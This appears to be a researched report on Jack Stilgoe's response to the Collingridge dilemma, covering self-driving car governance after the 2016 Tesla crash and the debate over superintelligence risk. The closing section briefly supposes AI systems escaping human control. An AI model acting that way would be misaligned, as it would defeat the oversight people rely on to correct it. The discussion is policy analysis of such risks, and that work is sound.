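# Jack Stilgoe on the Collingridge dilemma and the anticipatory governance of AI

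## Collingridge's dilemma and Stilgoe's answer to it

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in governing technology. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The British historian of science David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Scholars of emerging technologies have debated it ever since, and writers on AI policy now use it too.

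Jack Stilgoe is professor of science and technology policy at University College London. He has written books on geoengineering (*Experiment Earth*, 2015) and self-driving cars (*Who's Driving Innovation?*, 2020). He also worked with two British research councils on a framework for "responsible innovation", which the councils now use, according to the Centre for Climate Repair's short profile *Jack Stilgoe*. On AI, he argues that governments should act early and revise their rules often, rather than wait for proof of harm or rely on long-range forecasts.

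### The two halves of the dilemma

Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. Somebody has to know that the technology has or will have those effects, and somebody has to be able to change it to avoid them. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, there is an information problem because nobody knows enough about the harm to justify interfering. Later, the technology is entrenched, and in Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

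Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Those effects are now well known, but the car is very hard to change. Collingridge attributed this difficulty to interdependence. Technologies develop around one another, so changing the car also means changing the fuel supply, the roads and the suburbs.

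Azure Forum's *Emerging AI governance for international security* gives a smaller example from AI. Over a decade, open datasets led to new lines of research in computer vision, along with harmful biases.

The dilemma rests on assumptions that are open to question. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and notes that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma. He meant it as the start of an argument about how to keep technology controllable.

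### Collingridge's remedy: make mistakes cheap

Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to escape the dilemma by forecasting better. According to Croy, he counted among the doomed attempts Bayesian decision theory, in which a decision-maker gives each possible outcome a probability and picks the option with the highest expected value. Collingridge held that nobody can list the possible outcomes of a really new technology, let alone assign them probabilities, so people decide under ignorance. He took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that error is unavoidable and that no decision can be fully justified in advance. He thought people could instead arrange things so that they find their errors soon and can bear the consequences.

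Collingridge called such a decision "corrigible". A decision is highly corrigible if a mistake would cost little and people could discover and correct it quickly and cheaply. He regarded two other pieces of advice as equivalent: choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open. All of this requires monitoring, by which he meant continuing to search for errors in a decision's real consequences after it has been made.

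Genus and Stirling (2018) give a fuller list of Collingridge's remedies in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He wanted technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that a wrong choice makes little difference to the final result. When nobody can predict what a correction would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less. He identified long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology, and found them in nuclear power, high-rise system building, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

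Forecasts can make matters worse, for example through what Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Energy planners who fear a shortage assume generous growth in demand and build large plants to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The forecast then looks correct, partly because the planners built the extra plants.

Collingridge conceded that flexibility has disadvantages. The following example, with numbers invented for this report, shows when its benefits outweigh them. Suppose a regulator must choose between two designs of the same technology.

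| Design | Result if harmless | Result if harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | +10 | −50 |
| Reversible | +8 | −5 |

Let p be the chance that the technology turns out harmful. The irreversible design is worth 10(1 − p) − 50p on average, or 10 − 60p. The reversible design is worth 8(1 − p) − 5p, or 8 − 13p. The irreversible design is better only if p is below 2/47, about 4%. The choice depends only on whether p is above or below that threshold, so a regulator who can say only that p is between 10% and 60% has a very poor forecast but still knows to choose the reversible design.

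Collingridge would probably have objected to p, because he thought no one had even a rough probability. Croy, by contrast, argues that Collingridge cannot do without prediction. Someone has to decide how much flexibility to pay for, and early on no one can estimate what it will cost or save. If no one in 1908 could foresee the car's effect on the air, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either.

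In the example, the other numbers are therefore as doubtful as p. If the reversible design yields only 5 when harmless, the threshold rises from 4% to 10%. If instead the worst loss from the irreversible design is 10 rather than 50, the threshold rises from 4% to about 29%. So the regulator also needs some idea of how bad a mistake could be. Croy settles for a weaker rule, that developers should always include some corrigible options among those they pursue. This seems easier to defend than demanding that every technology be corrigible.

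Croy applied the rule to AI as it stood in 1996. Developers of teaching software could build expert systems, which take over the teacher's decisions, or decision support systems, which give the teacher better information. He judged decision support systems easier to correct because they leave most of the control with a person who can adapt to surprises.

### Stilgoe's framework

Collingridge says much more about what a governable technology looks like than about who should govern it, and Stilgoe's answer starts with the question of who. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten ask researchers, companies and funders to build up four capacities.

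Anticipation means thinking through several plausible futures to prepare for them, rather than predicting which one will happen. A research team can do this by writing scenarios of how people might use its product, misuse it or come to rely on it. Inclusion brings in people from outside the field, for instance through a public dialogue that a funder holds before setting its priorities. Reflexivity is the habit of examining one's own assumptions, which a team can support by having a social scientist work inside the laboratory and ask why the team frames its problem as it does. Responsiveness is the "capacity to change shape or direction" as public values and circumstances change. A funder can allow for this by releasing money in stages, and stopping or redirecting the work if the earlier steps give it reason to.

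Anticipation and inclusion address the dilemma's information problem by bringing concerns to light earlier, while responsiveness works against entrenchment. Genus and Stirling make the second connection too, seeing Collingridge's idea of corrigibility in responsiveness even where nobody cites him.

The framework also has a closer predecessor, the "anticipatory governance" of David Guston, of Arizona State University. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2013), Guston defined it as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". That last phrase comes close to summarizing the dilemma, though Guston did not claim to have a complete solution. The idea developed around nanotechnology and has three parts: foresight, engagement with the public, and integration, which means bringing social scientists into the research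 itself.

Stilgoe and Guston write in *Responsible research and innovation*, a chapter for a handbook of science and technology studies, that anticipatory governance had mostly been experimental work with volunteers, such as academic scientists willing to let social scientists into their work. They say the 2013 framework builds on this work and tries to connect its findings with the institutions that fund and direct innovation. Guston also co-wrote a version of the framework with Owen, Stilgoe and others, *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, which has "deliberative" where the 2013 article has "inclusion". Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a variant called AREA, for anticipation, reflection, engagement and action.

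Stilgoe also has a more political view of why technologies become hard to change. In *Responsible Innovation in a Messy World*, an interview for a Norwegian research-policy magazine, Koch suggested to him that innovation is too complex to steer, so one might as well go with the flow. "Well, whose flow?" Stilgoe replied. He said that technologies are out of control only if we choose to let them be, and that what looks like an inevitable path is a set of forgotten choices. He pointed to Britain's regulation of in vitro fertilisation, where the government treated a new clinical technique as a matter for ethical debate about who should own and control it. On AI, he objected that three or four companies controlled its direction and said that policymakers should ask how to diversify the field. That advice resembles Collingridge's about keeping options open, though Stilgoe did not mention him in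 the interview.

### How Stilgoe uses Collingridge

Stilgoe draws little on Collingridge explicitly. The 2013 article cites the dilemma as part of the case for responsible innovation. In his paper on the 2016 Tesla crash, Stilgoe argues that governing self-driving cars in the public interest means improving "social learning", the way a society and its institutions make sense of something new and change their conduct. This aim is close to Collingridge's continuing search for error. The publisher's text for *Who's Driving Innovation?*, which the bookseller Litnity reprints, describes the information problem without naming it, saying that we normally realise the effects of technological change "only in hindsight".

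In their handbook chapter, Stilgoe and Guston first list "entrenchment" among six scholarly terms for the way large technical systems gather momentum, alongside "lock-in" and "path dependency". They then quote the dilemma in full to show why governing by risk assessment fails with emerging technologies. A page later, they suggest that Collingridge's remedy, corrigibility, could serve as a recommendation for "meta-governance", by which they mean a duty to keep responsible choices possible for whoever has to make them later. This turns what Collingridge described as a property of good decisions into an obligation on institutions.

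Directly after quoting the dilemma, Stilgoe and Guston take up an objection to anticipation, their half of the answer. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues that we cannot see into the future world, and that those who try project today's concerns onto people who will not share them. He calls this paternalism. Stilgoe and Guston cite several replies. One is that anticipation can guide action now without correct predictions. Another, from the futures scholar Cynthia Selin, is that later generations are more likely to blame us for negligence than for paternalism. Stilgoe and Guston add that technology's promoters already use grand visions to claim money and loyalty, so somebody ought to put forward alternatives by democratic means. I think this last point is the strongest, because it does not depend on anyone's foresight being good.

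### Two criticisms

Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge far more than they engage with him, and they list the 2013 article among the works that invoke the dilemma. They find that most of these writers draw on the dilemma, some also draw on corrigibility, and hardly any draw on the rest of his work. The neglected ideas include his case for incrementalism (moving in small steps, with affected parties able to object at each one) and his distrust of experts, who he thought tend to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commission them. One of his examples was the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

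The charge fits Stilgoe in part. The handbook chapter has only one sentence on corrigibility and does not discuss lead times, unit size or fixed costs, which are the things a regulator could check. But Genus and Stirling also find gaps in Collingridge that Stilgoe's work tries to fill. Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology affects, or how to give them real influence against powerful interests. Inclusion is an attempt to do this, though Genus and Stirling doubt that responsible innovation has succeeded either. They say that in practice it has dealt mainly with scientists, funders and firms, and much less with citizens. They also concede that small steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which call for large, fast ones.

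The second criticism concerns the dilemma itself. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson agrees that knowledge and control conflict, but argues that the severity of the conflict varies widely between issues. A new technology often causes harm in a familiar way. If a novel factory emits a known pollutant, regulators understand the risk even if they do not understand the factory. They do gain control in such cases, though they tend to gain it late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began cleaning them up. Parson adds that late control counts as success only where the environment can withstand the delay.

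Parson also addresses nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of the dilemma. Engineers could not fully analyse how a reactor might fail, so they built in layers of redundant protection, and almost nobody opposed strict control. Parson puts the projected public deaths from radiation at Three Mile Island and Fukushima at about zero. For Chernobyl he gives roughly 35 early deaths and a projected 4,000 from cancer, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010 alone. These figures are fairly good evidence against the fear of catastrophe, but they have no bearing on Collingridge's other complaint, that large, capital-intensive plants are ruinously expensive to abandon if building them was a mistake.

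AI is one of the difficult cases in Parson's account. He calls it a "weakly defined" technology, meaning that the term covers many activities with different risks. Rules for everything called AI may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, and developers can avoid them by making small changes. Harm also depends heavily on how people choose to use such a technology, which nobody can predict from its design. Parson's criticism therefore weakens the dilemma as a general law, but the dilemma still largely holds for AI, Stilgoe's subject here.

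Parson's proposals for such cases partly overlap with Stilgoe's. He wants risk assessment to include disciplined speculation about how people might use a new capability. He also wants governments to impose some controls early, before they know exactly which ones they need, and to be able to tighten or loosen them as evidence comes in. But he would give more of this authority to technically expert bodies, including some power to decide which technologies and uses the rules cover. Parson acknowledges that this moves power away from democratic institutions and raises questions of legitimacy. Stilgoe wants the public involved in those decisions, and Collingridge, who was suspicious of experts, would have had his own reasons to oppose giving them more power.

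## Self-driving cars: what was learnt from the 2016 Tesla crash

In May 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla Model S hit a truck crossing the highway. He was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers, keeps its distance from the car ahead and can brake, but the driver must keep watching the road. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (2018), Stilgoe used the crash to study who learns what when companies develop a technology on public roads.

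Most of what anyone knows about the drive comes from the car's records. Brown drove for the first two and a half minutes of the 40-minute trip, then used Autopilot for the other 37 and a half and kept his hands off the wheel for 37 of them. He touched the wheel eight times, in response to warnings, and once went six minutes without touching it. The afternoon was clear and dry. The car was doing 74 mph in a 65 mph zone when it went under the trailer, which tore off its roof. Neither Brown nor Autopilot had braked. Investigators calculated that he would have had at least ten seconds to react if he had seen the truck.

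Ten seconds is enough time for a driver who is watching, but people who supervise a machine that rarely needs intervention tend to stop watching, as ergonomists already knew from aircraft autopilots. Stilgoe cites simulator studies in which distracted drivers took up to 40 seconds to regain full control of a car. Those drivers received a request to take over, but Brown did not, because his car had not detected the truck.

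### What each party learnt

The Florida police blamed the truck driver for failing to give way. Two federal agencies then investigated the crash because it seemed to be of a new kind. One of them, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), works out the causes of accidents but does not write rules. Tesla volunteered data from the car, which showed that the system had missed the truck, but a member of the board's staff said the data was "not sufficient to let us know why".

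The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls. Its January 2017 report assessed Autopilot's features separately and found that the emergency brake had worked as designed. The crash happened partly because of a known design limit. Tesla's supplier had built the brake to prevent rear-end collisions, and it was not expected to handle a truck crossing the road. The agency accepted Tesla's own research on whether drivers misunderstood the system, and mainly recommended that drivers read the manual and know the system's limits. Stilgoe calls this a missed opportunity and suspects that the agency would have framed the case differently if the car had killed a pedestrian.

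Tesla treated the crash as exceptional but still changed the software. The new version prompted drivers to touch the wheel more often, locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip if they ignored the prompts, and relied more on radar, which is better than a camera at detecting a white truck against a white sky. In September 2017 the NTSB named Autopilot's design as part of the probable cause, because it had let Brown disengage from driving for so long. One of the agency's staff said Tesla had done little to keep drivers from using the system on roads it was not designed for.

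In Collingridge's terms, the software was highly corrigible. Tesla could update every car over the air within months, and had already done so by the time NHTSA published its report. Stilgoe does not make this connection, but it helps explain what worried him. The mistake was easy to correct, but only Tesla could look for it properly or decide that it was a mistake.

### Privatised learning

Each Tesla sends driving data to the company, which uses it to improve the software in the whole fleet. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that when one car learns something, "they all learn it". Stilgoe contrasts this with social learning about the cars, which was slow and short of data. He calls the result a privatisation of learning. When the magazine Consumer Reports asked for a moratorium on Autopilot, Tesla replied that it made its decisions on "real-world data, not speculation by media", but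 nobody outside the company could check that data.

California asked companies testing self-driving cars to report each "disengagement", a moment when the technology fails and a human has to take over. Tesla's report for 2016 covered four test cars, which drove a total of 550 miles and disengaged about every three miles. By the end of that year, according to Tesla, its customers had driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot, almost two million for every mile in the report.

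The comparison is a little unfair, since the billion miles accumulated over more than one year and customers were supposed to be supervising a driver aid. But Brown was one of those customers, and the rules for tests did not cover the trips on which people were discovering how Autopilot could fail.

### Stilgoe's remedies

In *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* (2018), an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Stilgoe argued that regulators should require event data recorders, like the "black boxes" on airliners, so that investigators need not depend on a company's goodwill. He also wanted companies to share what they learn from crashes and near misses. He took up a proposal by the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London for a regulator, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, that would test systems before release and monitor them afterwards.

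Stilgoe's paper cites Collingridge only once, in passing. But in *Seeing Like a Tesla* (2017), he describes his project on self-driving cars as one of "anticipatory governance", Guston's term. *Governance cultures and sociotechnical imaginaries of self-driving vehicle technology* (Mladenović, Stead and colleagues, 2020) does name the Collingridge dilemma, and cites Stilgoe among the writers on the technology's consequences.

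If companies shared their data, outsiders would discover mistakes sooner, which would make early, revisable rules workable. A regulator could let a few cars onto certain roads under provisional rules, then tighten or relax those rules as reports came in. Without the reports, it would have to guess the right rules at the start or wait for a fatal crash before changing them.

The case for giving the public a say in the purposes of self-driving cars rests more on entrenchment, because roads are much harder to revise than software. Stilgoe's essay, drawing on the historian Peter Norton, recounts how the American car industry persuaded cities in the 1920s to reorganise their streets around cars, and people who crossed in the wrong place came to be called "jaywalkers". Self-driving cars could lead to similar changes. In 2015 a Volvo executive was showing a self-driving prototype to the mayor of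 Los Angeles when it lost its way, and the executive blamed the city's lane markings. If cities repaint roads, add special lanes or keep pedestrians away to suit the new cars, those choices will be hard to undo.

In late 2018, Britain held public dialogues on self-driving cars in five places. In each, about 30 people spent three days hearing about the technology and questioning experts. Stilgoe, who helped design and run the exercise, reports that participants wanted government oversight and wanted developers to share information. They also asked who would be in control and whether the cars would be available to everyone. *Rejecting acceptance*, a paper by people involved in two such dialogues, criticises the usual approach of treating the public as future users who must be made aware of a product and then accept it.

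### "Do the math"

The strongest objection to this is that caution leads to more deaths. Musk made it bluntly in 2016, after the editor of Fortune complained that Tesla had sold shares without disclosing the crash. He wrote that more than a million people die on the world's roads each year, and that about half of them would have lived if Autopilot had been "universally available". He later told journalists that they were "killing people" if they discouraged the use of autonomous vehicles.

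As a claim about 2016, this was badly exaggerated. Nobody had shown that Autopilot halved deaths, and it was in almost 100,000 cars out of more than a billion worldwide. Even at Musk's rate, a fleet of that size would have prevented about 50 deaths a year. But if a technology will eventually save half a million lives a year, a rule that delays its whole spread by one year will lead to about half a million more deaths in the end, however few cars have the technology today. This is a serious argument, and its force depends on how much a given rule delays the technology. Requiring approval before release could delay it a lot, while requiring companies to report crashes probably would not.

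The physicist Richard Jones argues more generally, in *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, a lecture posted on his blog, Soft Machines, that refusing to innovate is also irresponsible because people depend on technologies they cannot go on using. His main example is artificial fertiliser. By one estimate more than half the world would starve without it, and making it takes large amounts of fossil fuel. Jones discusses Collingridge's dilemma and finds it hard to see how to resolve it. He still supports responsible innovation, provided it is adaptive about risk rather than averse to it. His position is close to Stilgoe's, and it is a stronger argument against bans and long moratoria than against monitoring.

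Stilgoe answers Musk in both the paper and the essay. He says people reasonably care about the kind of risk they face as well as the number of deaths. They have to trust a complex, centralised system that they do not control and that can fail in new ways, such as through a software vulnerability. People take plane crashes seriously even though flying is safer than driving. He also objects that Musk looks only at outcomes. How a system reaches its decisions matters for holding its makers responsible. Its purpose also matters because technologies create winners and losers, and he writes that Autopilot "will never become universally available".

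That last point seriously weakens Musk's calculation, which assumed universal availability. The point about kinds of risk is harder to assess, because a public that dreads one kind of death more than another may choose rules under which more people die, and Stilgoe does not say how many extra deaths would be too many. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state road-safety offices, takes the opposite view. In its statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* (GHSA), its chief executive complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Stilgoe partly agrees, since he thinks people worry far too little about ordinary cars.

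### The robotaxi evidence

Much better evidence is available now than Musk had, but it concerns a different kind of car. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. These are "Level 4" vehicles, which do all the driving within set areas and conditions, whereas Autopilot was "Level 2", which requires a human to supervise throughout.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same cities. Because companies must report even minor scrapes that people often leave unreported, the researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. *Waymo's driverless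 cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by IIHS, the insurers' institute that published the study, reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes. The advantage was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

The severity figures may make Waymo look safer than it is. Electrek points out that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

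Waymo's own count is larger. In September 2026 it reported that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those numbers imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Deaths are still too rare to judge separately, since American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles on average, or about three over the distance Waymo's cars drove.

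Musk was right that software could be much safer than human drivers, and each year of delay to such a service now does harm, though much less than he suggested. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days, or roughly 45 a year. That number could rise quickly as the fleet grows.

Stilgoe got some things wrong too. He warned in 2018 that another Autopilot crash might threaten the technology's future if the public lacked confidence in it. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian as his essay went to press, but the industry carried on. He also expected proprietary data to reduce the public value of self-driving cars, but Waymo has built a strong safety record without the industry-wide sharing he called for.

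Stilgoe seems right about the need for public data. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Cruise had 50 crashes serious enough to count and Zoox had 10, but without their mileage outsiders cannot tell whether those results are good or bad. Nobody can apply Musk's own test, that the cars should be safer on average, without the kind of disclosure Stilgoe asked for.

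His worry about drivers who trust a partial system too much has also held up. His paper mentioned Comma.ai, a start-up selling a build-it-yourself self-driving kit. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the regulator opened an investigation into the company and its software in September 2026. The five crashes, all into stopped vehicles, killed three people and injured 11. The investigation has not yet established whether the software was at fault.

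Courts have begun to divide the blame differently from NHTSA's 2017 report. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2019, and assigned the rest to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone. Other cases are settled before a verdict. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links to a report that Tesla had settled a lawsuit over a deadly crash involving its newer Full Self-Driving system. Settlements compensate families, but the public usually learns less from them than from a trial.

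### The rules since the crash

American investigators no longer depend entirely on companies' goodwill. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that occur while automation is on or within 30 seconds of its use. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), they have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. Fines can reach about $139 million for a related series of violations. The agency has amended the order three times, so it is a fair example of a rule that changes with experience.

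It still falls short of what Stilgoe wanted. Companies need not report mileage, and they may ask the agency to keep confidential the three items that would most help an outsider work out why a crash happened: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Teoh and colleagues relied on the written accounts, and warn that coding them by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. The 2025 version also requires less reporting on systems like Autopilot. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash that ends only in a tow, a change Consumer Reports objected to.

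US regulators are only now preparing rules for how driverless cars must drive. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" for the cars, with tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends. It announced this after Waymo cars drove through construction zones at speed, failed to stop for school buses and got in the way of emergency crews. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles over the construction zones. A flaw in shared software can affect a whole fleet at once, which supports Stilgoe's argument about kinds of risk, though a recall can also correct the whole fleet at once. His 2018 essay ends with the words "Governance by accident continues", which still describe American practice fairly well.

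NHTSA has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will drive. The requirement makes little sense for such cars, but by Collingridge's standard a car without pedals is a less reversible choice, because its owners cannot drive it themselves if the software performs poorly.

Britain has put more of its rules in place before self-driving cars become common. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, much as the NTSB does. It also makes it an offence to market a driver aid in a way that could make people think it drives itself, which regulators in Germany and California complained the name Autopilot did. Much of this depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025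 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026. Britain therefore has a framework close to what Stilgoe recommended, but too little experience of running it to show whether it helps Britain learn any faster.

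## Superintelligence: preparing for the future without forecasting it

Regulators of self-driving cars can learn from crashes, but superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every kind of thinking, does not exist yet. Those who fear it think the first serious mistake could be one we have no chance to learn from. They usually argue that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate, become superintelligent, and turn out to have aims fatally at odds with ours. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces this argument to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014.

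Superintelligence is an awkward case for Stilgoe. He wants governments to act before they have proof of harm, which seems to favour acting on superintelligence now. But he also distrusts long-range forecasts, and the argument for acting now seems to depend on one.

### Stilgoe's case

In November 2017 Stilgoe discussed the subject on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*. The institute works on existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. Maynard, a physicist who studies risk at Arizona State University, said that people always get the future wrong. Stilgoe replied that anticipation is about "preparing us for the future rather than predicting the future".

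Stilgoe's example was the motor car, which Collingridge had also used, though Stilgoe did not mention him. Henry Ford could not have imagined the world his cars would create within 50 years. But Stilgoe thought carmakers could have anticipated some of the harm if they had talked to regulators and civil society. On this view, preparation depends more on whom innovators listen to than on how far ahead they can see.

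The interviewer, Ariel Conn, asked about superintelligence, which many researchers thought impossible or centuries away. Maynard worried that spending millions on a hypothetical threat would draw attention from problems such as algorithmic bias. Stilgoe agreed, and said the balance had tipped "far too much" towards the speculative and long-term, partly because the engineering problems were appealing. Scientists who assess a risk tend to frame it so that it has a scientific solution, he said, and for superintelligence that solution was "normally more AI not less AI", overseen by engineers rather than politicians. He was more hopeful about the campaign on autonomous weapons, which called for action from the people who control armed forces.

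Stilgoe (2023) developed the point about who is in charge in a June article for Research Professional News, after the British government announced an AI summit. In 1974 scientists paused research on recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering. The next year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed guidelines for continuing. Stilgoe objected that the researchers at this meeting, often described as a milestone in responsible science, had set the agenda for rules that would apply to them. Senator Ted Kennedy had complained at the time that they were "making public policy. And they were making it in private."

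AI had its own Asilomar meeting in 2017. Stilgoe thought it more inclusive than the first, but called its principles "weak and speculative" and said such principles had done little to make AI more ethical. He accepted that warnings from insiders such as Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google over his fears, were valuable, but objected that "alarm bells do not tell us what to do next". He thought science-fiction scenarios had become a way to avoid confronting present harms, and that governments risked "governing an imaginary technology rather than a real one". His 2024 article in *Science* is titled, in the same spirit, *Technological risks are not the end of the world*.

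Stilgoe has not set the argument out formally in these pieces, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can assign probabilities to the effects of a really new technology, or even list them all, so long-range forecasts are a poor basis for policy.
2. People can prepare for the future without such forecasts.
3. When developers describe the danger, they tend to describe one that they are best placed to solve, and so they keep control.
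4. Attention and money are limited, so a focus on distant dangers comes at the expense of people whom AI already harms.
5. Governments should therefore start from the AI that exists and from what the public cares about.

The first step weakens the fourth. If we know almost nothing about the probabilities, as Stilgoe said on the podcast, it is hard to see how he could know that superintelligence was getting too much attention. He can fairly say that present harms are certain and deserve more money, but that doesn't tell us how much to spend on the uncertain ones.

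### Do they always want more AI?

The third step looks weaker now than in 2017. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute itself called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), which criticises research on existential risk, describes a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety, a group worried about extinction, helped to draft. The bill would have created an oversight board, made safety testing compulsory and exposed companies to legal liability, but the state's governor rejected it in 2024. More recently, over 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for an international effort to manage the speed of AI development with both technical and governance tools, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an overview from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours.

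The Californian bill also slightly weakens the fourth step, because a state that had set up an oversight board for catastrophic risks could later have used it for everyday ones. But the bill was aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", in the words of a legislative analysis that Bareis and colleagues quote. Such models are close to what Stilgoe meant by an imaginary technology.

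His concern about who decides has held up better. The 1,350 employees are insiders, as the scientists at Asilomar were. In *AI’s existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) note that AI companies now warn of existential risks from their own products. They argue that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should demand more than promises of economic growth.

### Preparing without knowing the future

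The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, whose charge of paternalism Stilgoe and Guston had to answer, accepts the second step and takes it further than they do. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he argues that good governance does not require even tentative knowledge of what new technologies will bring. Firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power station, and learner drivers are ready for a child to run into the road after a ball. They know such things can happen because similar things have happened before, and Nordmann says they are anticipating the future only in a trivial sense.

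Nordmann's charge of paternalism concerns non-trivial futures, those in which new technology has made the world a different one. He adds that straining to see such a future can make people miss what is in front of them. Fracking, for example, was an old idea, but it surprised energy experts because they were watching for the latest scientific breakthroughs.

Stilgoe gives two examples to show the limits of anticipation. Sea levels are already rising, so we can extrapolate from the present. Mind-reading machines would need a series of breakthroughs, so he thinks it incoherent to try to anticipate their effects on privacy. We can still ask whether we would want them, treating the idea as a proposal rather than a prediction. He is equally sceptical of attempts to solve the Collingridge dilemma by finding a moment to intervene that is neither too early nor too late, and he regards the hope of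 controlling history in this way as hubris.

Nordmann does not discuss superintelligence in the paper. He distinguishes between outcomes that present trends will lead to, such as rising seas, and those that need breakthroughs that may never come. People disagree about which kind superintelligence is. Nordmann would probably say the second, since he warns against imagining that radically new capabilities will arrive like a rising tide. But his account does not justify ignoring the danger. Once some version of a failure has happened, preparing for a worse one is no more speculative than the preparations firefighters make.

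### How low should the bar be?

Another philosopher, Huw Price, defends paying attention to dangers that may never materialise. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) answers a *Nature* editorial that made a complaint similar to Stilgoe's, telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

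He illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, which Price suggests as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everybody. Dismissing the worry therefore requires extreme confidence, and he doubts that the critics who dismiss it have checked whether they are that confident.

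A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this establishes. Suppose a safety programme would halve the risk of a disaster that kills eight billion people, and a government could instead save 10,000 lives by spending the same money on present harms. The programme saves more lives on average if the chance of disaster is above one in 400,000. Now suppose the programme would remove only a millionth of the risk. Even if the disaster were otherwise certain, the programme would save 8,000 lives on average, fewer than spending the money on present harms. The size of the disaster is a reason to look for a programme that works, but it can't make an ineffective one worthwhile. Stilgoe's remark about alarm bells applies most strongly here.

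Arguments from tiny probabilities and enormous stakes can also prove too much. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* discusses "Pascal's mugging", in which many far-fetched hypotheses of this kind make rational decisions impossible. The paper recommends being confident of a lower bound on the probability before acting, and checking for other hypotheses with equal or greater claims. The danger from AI is not an arbitrary hypothesis, since some of the field's leading scientists take it seriously, though Price acknowledges that other major figures disagree.

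Price wants regulation to address both present and future risks instead of choosing between them, partly because decisions made now can heavily constrain later ones. This is the entrenchment half of the dilemma, and it is a good reason to count work on existential risk as anticipation in Stilgoe's sense. If governments waited for proof that AI could escape human control, they might get it only after people had come to depend on the systems or, in the worst case, when nobody could act on it.

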